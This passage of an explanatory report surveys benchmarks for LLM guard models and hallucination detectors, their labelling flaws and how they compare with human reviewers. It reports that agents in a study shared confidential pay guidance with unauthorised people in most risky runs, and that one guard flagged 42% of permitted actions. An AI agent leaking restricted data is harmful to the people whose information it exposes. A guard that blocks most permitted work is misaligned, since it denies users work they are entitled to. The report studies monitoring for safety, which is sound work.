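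Level 2 keeps this structure but rewrites the policy in invented terms that the policy defines, so the model can't rely on familiar ideas about privacy or fraud. These policies average 33 rules.

LLMs produced most of the benchmark. Grok-4.1 wrote the conversations, and three other models each wrote the policies for one level. The models that hadn't written a policy then voted on which of its rules the chatbot had broken. Human experts reviewed a random sample, agreed with more than 90% of the labels, and removed cases they disputed or found ambiguous.

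Some wrong labels probably remain. If 1% of labels were wrong and the errors were independent, 28% of the 33-rule policies would have at least one wrong label, and even a perfect model would appear to fail on those policies.

### Naming exactly the broken rules

The table gives the share of cases in which a model named all the broken rules and no others.

| Model | What it judged at once | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
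|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Whole policy | 41.0% | 30.2% | 13.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | Whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | One rule | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| DynaGuard-8B | One rule | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

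These scores leave out cases that a model refused to judge, which were 7.9% of the total for GPT-5.5 when it read whole policies.

An exact match is much harder than a correct "safe" or "unsafe" label. Suppose the shop's assistant promises a voucher and insults the customer, and the policy forbids both. A guard that detects only the voucher correctly labels the answer unsafe but gets no credit for an exact match. A guard that finds both violations but wrongly adds a third gets no credit either. The conversations in SafePyramid break several rules on average, so a guard that labeled every one of them unsafe would probably do well if it were scored only on the "safe" or "unsafe" label.

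GPT-5.5 was right about most individual rules. Zhang and colleagues also report how far each model's list of broken rules differed from the reference list. Those figures imply that GPT-5.5 made about 0.6 errors per conversation at level 0, one at level 1, and two or three at level 2, so it judged roughly 96% of individual rules correctly at levels 0 and 1, and 91–94% at level 2. The fall in exact matches from 54% to 35% could therefore come almost entirely from having more rules to judge.

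The best measure depends on what happens after a reply is flagged. The shop can block a reply knowing only that something is wrong, but it needs to know which rule the reply broke to rewrite the right sentence or explain the flag to staff.

OpenAI uses a similarly strict internal test, which gives the model several policies at once and counts its answer for a text as correct only if it labels the text correctly under every policy. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3%, slightly above the much larger gpt-5-thinking at 43.2%. OpenAI's unreleased Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%.

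### Judging one rule at a time

gpt-oss-safeguard improved most when it was given one rule at a time, which raised its level 1 score from 2.0% to 42.3%. Each rule came with the relevant parts of the policy, so the model didn't have to search the whole policy for an exception. The smaller model seems able to apply most rules but unable to keep track of a full policy.

This method takes about 29 model calls for an average level 1 policy, and someone has to work out beforehand which rules affect one another. With it, GPT-5.5 improved at level 1 but did worse at level 0, and neither model exceeded 13% at level 2.

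More reasoning helped mainly with complicated policies. On a measure that allows some errors in longer lists, GPT-5.5 scored 5.5 percentage points higher at level 1 and 14.5 higher at level 2 with its highest reasoning setting than with its lowest. Claude Opus 4.7 also did better when run in Claude Code, software that lets the model work through a task in steps. On a sample of 900 cases, its exact matches at level 1 rose from 33.3% to 41.1%, while its score at level 0 hardly changed.

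SafePyramid has no human baseline, so it isn't clear how bad a score of 12.9% is. Trained reviewers might also miss something when applying 33 rules full of invented terms, and few real policies are written like that. Models newer than those Zhang and colleagues tested may do better, but no results for them appear to have been published.

### Keywords and exceptions

At level 0, most errors involved rules where the conversation made clear whether the chatbot had broken them. The model often erred because it matched words in the rule with words in the conversation without checking who said them or what they meant. For example, "I can't promise you any compensation" contains the key words of the shop's rule but obeys it. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement that the chatbot had denied or attributed to someone else as the chatbot's own. Toxicity classifiers raise similar false alarms over quoted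 insults.

At level 1, exceptions caused the most errors for most models. A model would apply an exception because one phrase resembled it, despite evidence that it didn't apply. For example, if a customer wrote, "Your manager was very helpful last week," a guard might treat this as approval for the voucher and fail to flag a real violation.

Conditions caused more trouble at level 2. In one case, GPT-5.5 listed the conditions as broken rules, when it should have used them to decide whether the chatbot had broken other rules. It had handled the same kind of condition correctly when it was written in ordinary language.

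### When reasoning is worth the time

Kazemi Rad and colleagues at the bank Capital One built AdaGuard, a model that checks users' prompts rather than a model's answers. It reads a prompt with a list of policies, decides for each policy whether to reason first, and returns "violation" or "compliance".

Most of AdaGuard's training data was synthetic. LLMs turned the categories in public safety datasets into written policies, sometimes writing several policies of varying scope for the same category. Other LLM calls supplied the verdicts, the reasoning and an estimate of difficulty based on how often three models agreed. AdaGuard first learned to imitate these examples.

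It then learned by trial and error when to reason. Whenever it chose to reason about a policy, the software also made it answer without reasoning, and compared the verdicts:

- If reasoning corrected a wrong verdict, the model scored 1.5.
- If both verdicts were right, it scored 1.0 on a hard case and 0.8 on an easy one.
- If both were wrong, it lost 0.75.
- If reasoning spoiled a correct verdict, it lost 1.25.

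The software adjusted these scores using another model's assessment of the reasoning. A well-written argument could not raise the score if no reasoning was needed, or reduce the penalty for a wrong verdict.

The next table shows the average F1 on six test sets, five of them public, and the average time per example.

| Guard model | F1 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 74.6% | 0.8 |
| DynaGuard-8B, with reasoning | 83.9% | 6.7 |
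| AdaGuard, never reasoning | 89.3% | 2.6 |
| AdaGuard, choosing when to reason | 90.3% | 7.5 |
| AdaGuard, always reasoning | 89.7% | 11.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 90.5% | 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | 82.0% | 63.0 |

Letting the model choose when to reason took about a third less time than always reasoning. But reasoning added only one point to the average, so a team that needs quick replies might reasonably leave it off. The benefit was larger on difficult policies, though even there reasoning can introduce errors. Near the end of training, it corrected about 23% of the verdicts the model chose to reason about and changed about 17% from right to wrong. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the highest effort setting took almost eight times as long as the lowest and was less accurate.

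AdaGuard has about 4 billion parameters, so matching a 20-billion-parameter guard is a good result. However, the policies in its sixth test set came from the same process that produced its training data. Kazemi Rad and colleagues have not yet tested it on policies from a live service.

### Missed violations and false alarms

An F1 score doesn't show whether a guard blocks too much or misses too much. Feng and colleagues published enough detail to calculate both error rates for several models, including their own AdaGuard. Their test set, AdaptiveSafety, contains 1,000 records of user requests and agents' actions, half of which break the accompanying policy. Each policy has 1 to 100 rules. Some records come in pairs in which the agent does the same thing, but a change in the policy makes it a violation in one of them.

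| Model | AdaptiveSafety: violations missed | AdaptiveSafety: false alarms | DynaBench: violations missed | DynaBench: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B (Feng and colleagues) | 17.8% | 3.2% | 25.1% | 21.4% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 27.0% | 44.8% | 31.1% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2% | 41.6% | 25.1% | 9.1% |
| Jev | 11.8% | 23.4% | 28.1% | 5.1% |

Each specialised guard raised far fewer false alarms on its own developers' test than on the other test. This is partly because DynaGuard is designed for conversations, while AdaptiveSafety mostly tests actions. GPT-5.2 missed the fewest violations on AdaptiveSafety, but it also flagged 42% of permitted actions, and a service that blocked that many would be unusable.

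A guard for a single, detailed policy can do better. *PolicyGuard* (2026) presents one that checks whether prompts to coding assistants would reveal confidential information. In its developers' test of 927 prompts, it missed 3.5% of violations (13) and wrongly blocked 3.0% of permitted prompts (17).

PolicyGuard's accuracy was 96.8% with the detailed policy and 64.6% with a one-line version. It was 61.4% with irrelevant text about as long as the detailed policy, so the improvement came from the policy's content rather than the prompt's length.

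Concerns about misuse can also affect when a company releases a model. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco reported that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development (*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). According to AppleInsider, the company wants time for better testing and security work to make the models harder to misuse (*Anthropic pauses advanced AI model release to enhance safety & security*, 2026).

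### Violations that the text doesn't show

If the shop allows only vouchers that a manager has approved, the message "A £50 voucher is on its way to you" may comply with the policy or break it. The guard can't tell which, however well it interprets the sentence, because it can't see the approval record.

Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, studied this problem at the software company Atlassian. In one case, a user asks an agent to share a folder of onboarding documents with a new engineer. One file, "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only managers and personnel staff may see. The agent can't tell this from the file's name or the folder listing, so it shares the file.

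The test has 60 cases like this and 60 safe ones. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic acted as the agent, and the researchers reviewed all 600 runs by hand. The agents broke the policy in 286 of the 300 risky runs (95.3%). Their instructions were to act quickly and avoid unnecessary questions, which probably raised the rate.

Adding the general rules to the instructions reduced violations to 40.7%, even though the agents still couldn't see which files or people the rules covered. The effect varied a lot between models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 breaking the policy in 25% of the risky cases and GPT-5.4 nano in 85%.

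Wu and Gong then checked the original runs with two detectors. One searched only the visible text for sums of money and words such as "salary". It had 96% precision but only 40% recall. They point out that commercial products are more sophisticated, though any detector limited to the text would lack the same facts.

The other detector, Sentinel, had access to the company's records of people, documents and projects. It works as follows:

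1. It translates the agent's action into a change to the records, for example "the pay guidance has now gone to David Liu".
2. It makes that change in a temporary copy.
3. It checks the copy against seven rules, such as a ban on sending internal information to outsiders.
4. It allows the action, blocks it or asks for confirmation.

Sentinel also tracks which documents the agent has read. If the agent reads an internal financial report and later emails a summary to an outside partner, Sentinel can block the email, even though the agent was allowed to read the report.

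Sentinel judged 93.0% of the runs correctly. It blocked 88% of the violations and wrongly stopped or questioned five of 295 safe runs. The test was favourable because Wu and Gong wrote the records, rules and cases themselves, and the records were complete. A real company would have to keep its own records accurate. Even with complete records, Sentinel missed some violations because its rules didn't cover every situation.

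### Instructions or examples

A developer can also convey a policy by showing the model past decisions. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compared the two approaches on ModerationBench, which contains 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, often with images, rather than chatbot answers.

Two of the researchers labelled every post, and a third settled disagreements. The first two reached a kappa of 0.813. None of them was a professional moderator. The benchmark has four groups of 1,000 posts:

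| Group | Judged unsafe by the researchers |
|---|---|
| Random posts | 2.7% |
| Posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful | 83.7% |
| Unlabelled posts most similar to those | 34.6% |
| Posts from verified organisations | 0.0% |

The 34.6% shows that Bluesky's moderation missed many harmful posts, but it isn't an estimate for the whole site, because the researchers chose posts that closely resembled known violations.

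The instructions given to the models included different amounts of the policy. The shortest version had 242 words defining the labels. Longer versions added the reasons behind the policy, detailed rules and exceptions, or both. With definitions alone, the models flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%.

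As examples, the researchers showed the models ten past decisions for each type of harm and ten safe posts. Typical examples of each harm worked best. When the researchers instead chose the past violations most similar to the new post, the models flagged too much, especially as "rude", probably because a harmless post looks suspicious beside similar posts that broke the rules.

These are the results on random posts, using the full policy or the typical examples:

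| Model | Precision, instructions | Recall, instructions | Precision, examples | Recall, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.88 |

With examples, Gemma 4 and GPT-5.6 caught more harmful posts but also raised more false alarms. Each recall figure is based on fewer than 30 unsafe posts, so small differences mean little. Bluesky's own system had a precision of 1.00 but a recall of 0.12.

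Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts with text and images per minute with the full policy, but only about ten when it also had to read examples of past decisions. A model can also repeat mistakes in those examples, and the researchers disagreed with about a sixth of Bluesky's labels.

Specialised guards did poorly here. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 on random posts with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, while the general model it was built from reached 0.44. Shieldstral, a guard that can read a new policy, caught nearly all the harmful posts but flagged 34% of the random ones. Developers trained both guards to check chatbot conversations, so these results may be a poor measure of how well they do that job.

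Models sometimes interpreted the policy differently even when given its full text. Gemma 4 labeled some posts rude that Qwen3.5 labeled safe, with Gemma citing the definition of rudeness and Qwen citing the exceptions. When two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision where the two disagreed, the researchers' agreement with each other was low, with a kappa of only 0.27.

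## Why do benchmark scores often fail to carry over?

Like guard models, detectors of factual errors often do much better on some tests than on others. A detector can be almost perfect on one dataset and no better than guessing on another, either because it learned something peculiar to the first dataset or because the two scores measure different things.

### When the prompt contains the answers

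*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets, mainly with the open model Llama-3.3-70B. Nearly all the methods use activations, token probabilities or repeated answers. In the study's setup, the prompts for four of the datasets contained both a correct answer and a false one. In one of these datasets, *HaluEval* (2023), ChatGPT wrote the false answers. A detector can do well on such data by picking up differences between the two texts, even if the activations contain no sign of uncertainty.

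To measure this effect, the researchers added a control that has no access to the model. It turns each answer into a list of word frequencies, gives rare words more weight, and calculates how similar the lists are. The table shows AUROC for the control and three of the methods. DRIFT, the researchers' own probe, uses changes in activations between layers. SAPLMA is an older probe.

| Dataset | Both answers in prompt | Text control | DRIFT | SAPLMA | SelfCheckGPT |
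|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Yes | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Legal questions | Yes | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| MedHallu | Yes | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | Yes | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| HaluBench | No | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| RAGTruth | No | n/a | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The clearest result comes from a second run on HaluEval, where DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model answered freely, without the two answers in its prompt.

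The control is weaker evidence. Its published formula compares the false answer with the correct one, which a detector in real use doesn't have. A score of 0.98 may only show how easy the task is when the correct answer is available. Most methods also gained nothing from the leaked answers. Six of the 22 scored 0.86 or more on HaluEval, but 15 scored between 0.43 and 0.58, so removing the answers could not lower their scores much.

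### Who wrote the "free" answers?

Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), who introduced HaluBench in *Lynx*, took about 10,000 of its 15,000 items from HaluEval. For four of the other five parts, they used correct answers from existing datasets and had GPT-4o alter some to make them false. The labels mostly follow from this procedure, and people agreed with 94% of a sample of 200. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe HaluBench differently, as freely generated answers labelled by an automated judge.

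The labels are therefore probably better than *PARALLAX* suggests, but most of the errors aren't natural, so the two probes' score of 0.91 doesn't show that they can detect a model's own mistakes. A version of DRIFT trained on HaluEval scored 0.73 on HaluBench, its best result on any dataset other than HaluEval, perhaps because the two datasets overlap.

RAGTruth contains natural errors. According to the study's conclusion, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, but the results table also includes a 0.39 and a 0.78. The text doesn't explain the 0.78, which came from a method that measures how much activations vary across ten answers. The test set had only 100 of the study's 500 RAGTruth answers, so a detector that guessed at random would often score anywhere from 0.38 to 0.62.

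The activations came from running each prompt and its finished answer through the tested model. Llama-3.3-70B wrote none of RAGTruth's answers, which come from six older models, so the result doesn't show whether Llama's activations reveal its own errors. This mismatch probably isn't the main cause of the low scores, since Obeso and colleagues found that probes lose little accuracy on other models' text.

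The low scores in *PARALLAX* also don't apply to trained text checkers, which the study didn't include. LettuceDetect, which is one such checker, and the probe built by Rathmayr and colleagues both did much better on RAGTruth. The probe's result shows that activations can be useful there too. *PARALLAX* trained its probes on only about 400 RAGTruth answers, which may explain part of the difference.

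### A shortcut in RAGTruth

Some high scores on RAGTruth come from recognising the type of task. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues found in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) that 86% of Llama-2-7B's descriptions of businesses contained a hallucination, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. In their tests, a rule that flagged all business descriptions and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.70 for SAPLMA and 0.73 for ReDeEP, a more elaborate detector that measures how much the model relies on the document and how much on its own memory.

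ReDeEP's results on the separate tasks are much worse:

| Answers from Llama-2-7B | ReDeEP's AUROC |
|---|---|
| Business descriptions | 0.40 |
| Questions | 0.64 |
| Summaries | 0.58 |
| All three together | 0.73 |

The combined score is higher than any of its parts because AUROC compares every faulty answer with every sound one. Many of those pairs consist of a faulty description and a sound summary, and a detector can rank them correctly just by giving descriptions higher scores. The task is easy to recognise because only the descriptions are written from structured data. A simple probe on Llama-2-7B's activations identified the descriptions perfectly.

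MiniCheck shows the same pattern in tests by Rathmayr and colleagues, where it scored higher on all tasks combined than on any single one. *PARALLAX* lists its RAGTruth sample as news and questions. If the sample left out the business descriptions, the detectors couldn't have used this shortcut, which would also help explain their low scores.

### One marked phrase, several scores

For detectors that mark faulty words, the score depends on the scoring rule, as with "60 days" earlier, and also on how much text the annotator marked. Suppose the shop's assistant writes "Our shop opened in May 1990", the whole date is wrong, and a detector marks "May 1990". Three annotators might mark different stretches of text:

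| Annotator's mark | Exact match | Character F1 | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1990" | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| "May 1990" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "opened in May 1990" | 0 | 0.62 | 1 |

Exact match requires the two marks to have identical boundaries, and containment requires the detector's mark to lie inside the annotator's. Character F1 is twice the number of shared characters divided by the combined length of the two marks. For the longest mark, it is $2 \times 8/(8+18) = 0.62$.

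In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov give an example of a single prediction that scores between 0.27 and 1.00, depending on whether the annotators marked characters, words, names or sentences, and on the metric normally used with each unit.

Their comparison of human annotators with one another shows a similar effect. When the reference changed from words marked by most other annotators to words marked by any other annotator, the average exact-match score fell from 0.29 to 0.07, while containment rose from 0.41 to 0.75. A team could therefore report much higher or much lower scores without changing the detector.

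Belikova and Rykov recommend reporting containment with a measure of overlap, because containment gives full credit even for a single marked character. In their test, single-character marks scored 1.00 for containment but 0.06 for character F1.

### Errors written on purpose

Researchers often create test data by asking a model to write false answers, because the answers then need almost no separate labelling. A detector trained on such errors may learn how the model writes when it is told to be wrong. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* compares a Mistral-7B model, trained separately on each dataset, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a judge without that training. The paper's own dataset, TRIVIA+, contains natural answers with human labels. The false-positive rates in this table are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

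| Dataset | Errors | Trained: F1 | Trained: recall | Trained: false positives | Judge: F1 | Judge: recall | Judge: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Deliberate | 0.996 | 99% | 0.1% | 0.825 | 87% | 24% |
| RAGTruth (questions) | Natural | 0.671 | 70% | 9% | 0.617 | 86% | 21% |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 0.663 | 77% | 30% | 0.694 | 82% | 29% |

The trained detector is far better on deliberate errors. The judge's F1 also falls on RAGTruth, but its recall and false-positive rate hardly change. Its F1 falls because only about 18% of the RAGTruth test answers are faulty, compared with half in HaluEval, so a larger share of its flags are false alarms. Deliberate errors seem to be much easier mainly for detectors trained on similar ones.

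*Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Chundru and Biswas, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.977 on HaluEval. The detector's F1 on summaries fell by 24% without the source document, so it does seem to use the source. Chundru and Biswas then trained a small model to hallucinate less, and the detector's estimate of that model's hallucination rate fell from 85.5% to 37.7%. If the detector partly responds to the style in which ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers, some of that drop may reflect a change in style rather than fewer hallucinations.

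Training on artificial errors can still work. In *HalluPeer* (2026), a detector trained only on errors that a model had inserted into scientific peer reviews found all 20 real errors in a set of 1,161 reviews. Its false-positive rate was 22.1%, which means about 250 false alarms and a precision of about 7%. Because the set had so few real errors, the detector's true recall could also be well below 100%.

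Some datasets, which Belikova and Rykov call semi-natural, fall between the two kinds. PsiloQA, for example, contains answers that models gave without seeing the document they needed. The models made these errors themselves, but this kind of error is more common in such a test than in ordinary use.

### Labels that share the detector's mistakes

Many researchers labeled natural model answers by comparing each one with a short reference answer. A common measure, ROUGE-L, counts the words that both texts share in the same order. Suppose the reference is "1921" and the model writes "Einstein won the prize in 1921". One of the six words matches, so the ROUGE-L F1 score is $2 \times 1/(6+1) = 0.29$. This is below the usual threshold of 0.3, so the correct answer is labeled a hallucination.

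*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested how much this matters by relabelling answers with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. On Mistral-7B's answers to questions from Google searches, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but it is 31% of the original score. Semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers, perplexity's average AUROC over three datasets rose slightly.

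ROUGE-L penalises long answers, so a detector that merely responds to length can score well. Simple statistics about answer length sometimes did as well as semantic entropy. When three people checked 200 answers, they confirmed 40% of the hallucinations that ROUGE-L had identified and 74% of those that the judge had. The sample included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both would probably do better on ordinary answers.

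LLM labels are an improvement, but they favour detectors that resemble the labeller. Chen and colleagues measured this on TRIVIA+ by scoring detectors against an LLM's labels and then against human labels. The LLM's labels were right 74.9% of the time.

| Detector | F1 with LLM labels | F1 with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge with three examples | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| LLM judge with an optimised prompt | 0.91 | 0.67 |
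| SelfCheckGPT using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Trained Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The labeller appears to be the same judge without the examples, so the first two detectors repeat many of its mistakes, and the test counts these mistakes as correct. The trained Mistral model resembles the labeller least and gains only 0.05. The same problem could affect Li and colleagues' OpenHalDet, whose labels come from GPT-4o-mini.

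Even two LLM judges may apply different definitions of hallucination. *CHORD* (2026), a detector study, counts "I don't know" as a sound answer, while *The Illusion of Progress* counts a refusal as a hallucination. Flagging every admission of doubt would therefore lower a detector's score in the first study and raise it in the second.

### New subjects, languages and models

A detector can do well on a test with good labels and natural errors and still fail elsewhere. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers to detect hallucinations from the activity of individual neurons in five small models, using six kinds of task, including trivia, law, finance and code. AUROC averaged 0.783 on the kind of task a classifier had trained on and 0.563 on the others.

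The task format changed along with the subject. The finance task is to judge whether a phrase is positive or negative, and the code task is to judge whether a program has a security flaw. Wrong answers on these tasks aren't hallucinations in the usual sense, so a detector may transfer better than this result suggests from, say, history questions to law questions.

Transfer between more similar tasks can fail too. Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of reading questions. Their overall AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.55, about chance level. By contrast, the detector in *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), which measures how a model reacts to small disturbances, was trained on trivia and scored 0.85 with a Mistral model and 0.71 with a Qwen model on DROP, another reading test.

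A detector that scores well in English may do worse in other languages. The detector in *MultiHaluDet* (2026), which uses Mistral-7B's activations, scored 98.4% on HaluEval in English, 96.2% in French and 78.5% in Amharic. Mistral-7B was trained on little Amharic, so its activations probably contain less useful information in that language. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) found that in languages such as Bengali and Urdu, detection accuracy fell much less than the models' accuracy at answering questions. The two findings are compatible, because a detector's accuracy can fall in a language while the accuracy of the model it checks falls further. The shop would still need to test each language, because a threshold set on English answers may give a different false-positive rate in Urdu.

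A detector's accuracy can also depend on which model wrote the answers. Obeso and colleagues found that all their probes did better on answers from smaller models than on those from larger ones. They suggest that a large model may state correct facts that a smaller detector hasn't learned, so the detector can't tell them from inventions. But *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a detector trained on mathematics written by GPT-4o-mini that also worked well on answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B. Detection may transfer better in mathematics because checking a calculation doesn't require knowledge of obscure facts. Neither study tested answers from the frontier models of late 2026.

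### Testing a detector before use

The shop should start with answers its current assistant gave to real customers, and repeat the test when it changes the model. A random sample shows how common errors are, but it may contain too few to estimate recall precisely. If 2% of answers are faulty, a sample of 1,000 contains only about 20 errors. Adding answers that a detector has flagged would supply more errors, but only of the kinds that the detector can find.

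Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing any detector with a trivial rule. The shop's rule might flag long answers, or every answer about refunds. The shop can also run the detector without the refund document. If the score barely changes, the detector isn't checking answers against the document.

The labels should come from people who haven't seen the detector's verdicts. If an LLM helps with the labelling, it shouldn't be the model that the detector uses, and people should check a sample of its labels, including some for answers it passed.

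Finally, the shop needs to compare detectors at the same false-positive rate. On RAGTruth, the judge caught 86% of faulty answers and the trained Mistral model caught 70%, but the judge also flagged more than twice as many sound ones, so these figures don't show which is better. The shop could set each detector's threshold on one set of answers so that it flags 1% of the sound ones, then measure recall and the false-positive rate on a second set. It also needs a large sample. If a detector flags 3 of 300 sound answers, its measured false-positive rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%.

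## How do detectors compare with human reviewers?

Reference labels usually come from people, who also miss errors. Before deciding whether a detector is good enough, the shop needs to know how well its staff would do the same job.

### Errors that people let through

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this with doctors. In a simulation, they gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-drafted reply, and asked them to edit the drafts before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

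- One misspelt the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In a study of 20 physicians reviewing AI-drafted patient messages, four of the drafts contained errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 physicians, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The average physician missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 35% to 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only five noticed the error involving ketoacidosis, but 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

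Biro and colleagues suggest that the sound drafts made the physicians less watchful. If that's right, a better drafting model could make people worse at noticing the errors that remain. But all the physicians worked from AI drafts, so the study can't show how often they would have made the same mistakes if they had written the replies themselves.

Nobody ran a detector on these drafts, but some of the errors look easier for software to catch than others. A list of real drug names would probably catch the misspelling, and checking the vaccination advice against an up-to-date guideline would reveal the error. The ketoacidosis reply is harder to catch because every sentence in it about stomach viruses could be true, so a detector that checks one claim at a time might find nothing to flag.

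Ordinary users also have trouble spotting errors, partly because chatbots write so smoothly. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports an experiment by Liao and Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong. Tools for verifying the answers made users more sceptical, which is useful only if they mainly doubt the wrong answers.

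### How often reviewers agree

Reviewers can't all be right when they disagree, so their disagreement rate gives a rough idea of how often they make mistakes. That rate depends heavily on the task. In *SAGE* (2025), annotators judged short answers to factual questions and agreed on 97–98% of them. Most such answers are a name or a date, which leaves little room for interpretation.

Medical answers leave much more room for disagreement between reviewers. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese medical benchmark, two physicians judged whether answers from Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 met written criteria. They agreed on 75.6% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.51. The researchers also converted each physician's verdicts into a score for each answer, with 1 as full marks, and the two physicians' scores differed by 0.235 on average.

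The largest of these studies, *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), split summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, some written by doctors and some by an LLM, into 13,290 statements. Three clinicians compared each statement with the patient's notes and labelled it "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed". The 25 clinicians who took part spent 1,618 hours on this, or about two and a half minutes per label, which is a short time to search a hospital patient's notes.

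Three clinicians judged single claims from the LLM's summaries, and pairs of them agreed 88.5% of the time. Most of that agreement was on claims that none of the three had marked "not supported". Where at least one had, pairs agreed only 34% of the time. That is close to the 33% expected if two clinicians always agreed and the third dissented, since only one of the three pairs would then agree. This suggests that all three rarely agreed that a claim was unsupported.

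Agreement was lower still on the doctors' own summaries, at 73.3% for single claims. The doctors had drawn on bedside conversations and notes from other wards, which the clinicians checking the summaries didn't have, so the clinicians had to decide whether a statement conflicted with the notes they had or wasn't in them.

### Four different comparisons

"As accurate as a human" can mean several things. Researchers may compare a detector with one reviewer, with the majority of several reviewers, with an expert, or with an expert who has searched for evidence. The same detector gets a different score each time. Suppose it is right about 94% of claims, and that its mistakes are independent of the reviewers' mistakes. The accuracies of the reviewers here are invented:

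| Source of the reference labels | Labels that are right | Agreement with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 76% |
| Majority of three such reviewers | 90% | 85% |
| One expert | 94% | 89% |
| Expert who has searched for evidence | 99% | 93% |

The agreement rate in the first row is the share of cases where both are right plus the share where both are wrong: $0.94 \times 0.80 + 0.06 \times 0.20 = 0.76$. Here the reviewer's mistakes cause most of the disagreement, but a published test would probably count all of it as detector error.

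Detectors and human reviewers probably don't make mistakes independently, since a false claim that sounds plausible may fool both. Their agreement then overstates the detector's accuracy, and adding more reviewers of the same kind doesn't help much. An expert who looks up the answer is more likely to expose these shared mistakes.

The labels in the table also come from different review methods, which fix different problems. Voting among reviewers removes careless slips, expertise removes misunderstandings, and a search supplies facts that the reviewer didn't know. A physician who hasn't seen a patient's notes may be a worse judge of a discharge summary than a medical student who has read them.

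### When models disagree with the label

Some of a detector's apparent false alarms are errors that the annotators missed. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such errors in two collections of news summaries, QAGS-C (235 summaries) and SummEval (1,600). Each label came from the judgements of three experts. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked every summary against its article, gave a reason, and quoted the first unsupported phrase they found.

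Both models agreed with the label on 83% of QAGS-C and 85% of SummEval. Two adjudicators then re-examined all 41 of the remaining summaries from QAGS-C and the first 100 from SummEval. In many of these, the two models agreed with each other against the label:

| What both models concluded | QAGS-C: final label sided with the models | SummEval: final label sided with the models |
|---|---|---|
| The summary has unsupported content | 9 of 10 | 34 of 34 |
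| The summary is sound | 6 of 11 | 21 of 29 |
| Both kinds together | 15 of 21 (71%) | 55 of 63 (87%) |

When both models flagged a summary that the experts had passed, the final label agreed with the models in 43 of 44 cases. When both passed a summary that the experts had marked as faulty, it agreed with the models in only 27 of 40. Both the annotators and the models had missed real errors in these collections.

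Part of this comes from how SummEval labels summaries. It counts a summary as faulty if any of the three experts gave it less than full marks for consistency, so some of the "faulty" summaries that the models passed may have raised only a minor doubt in one expert.

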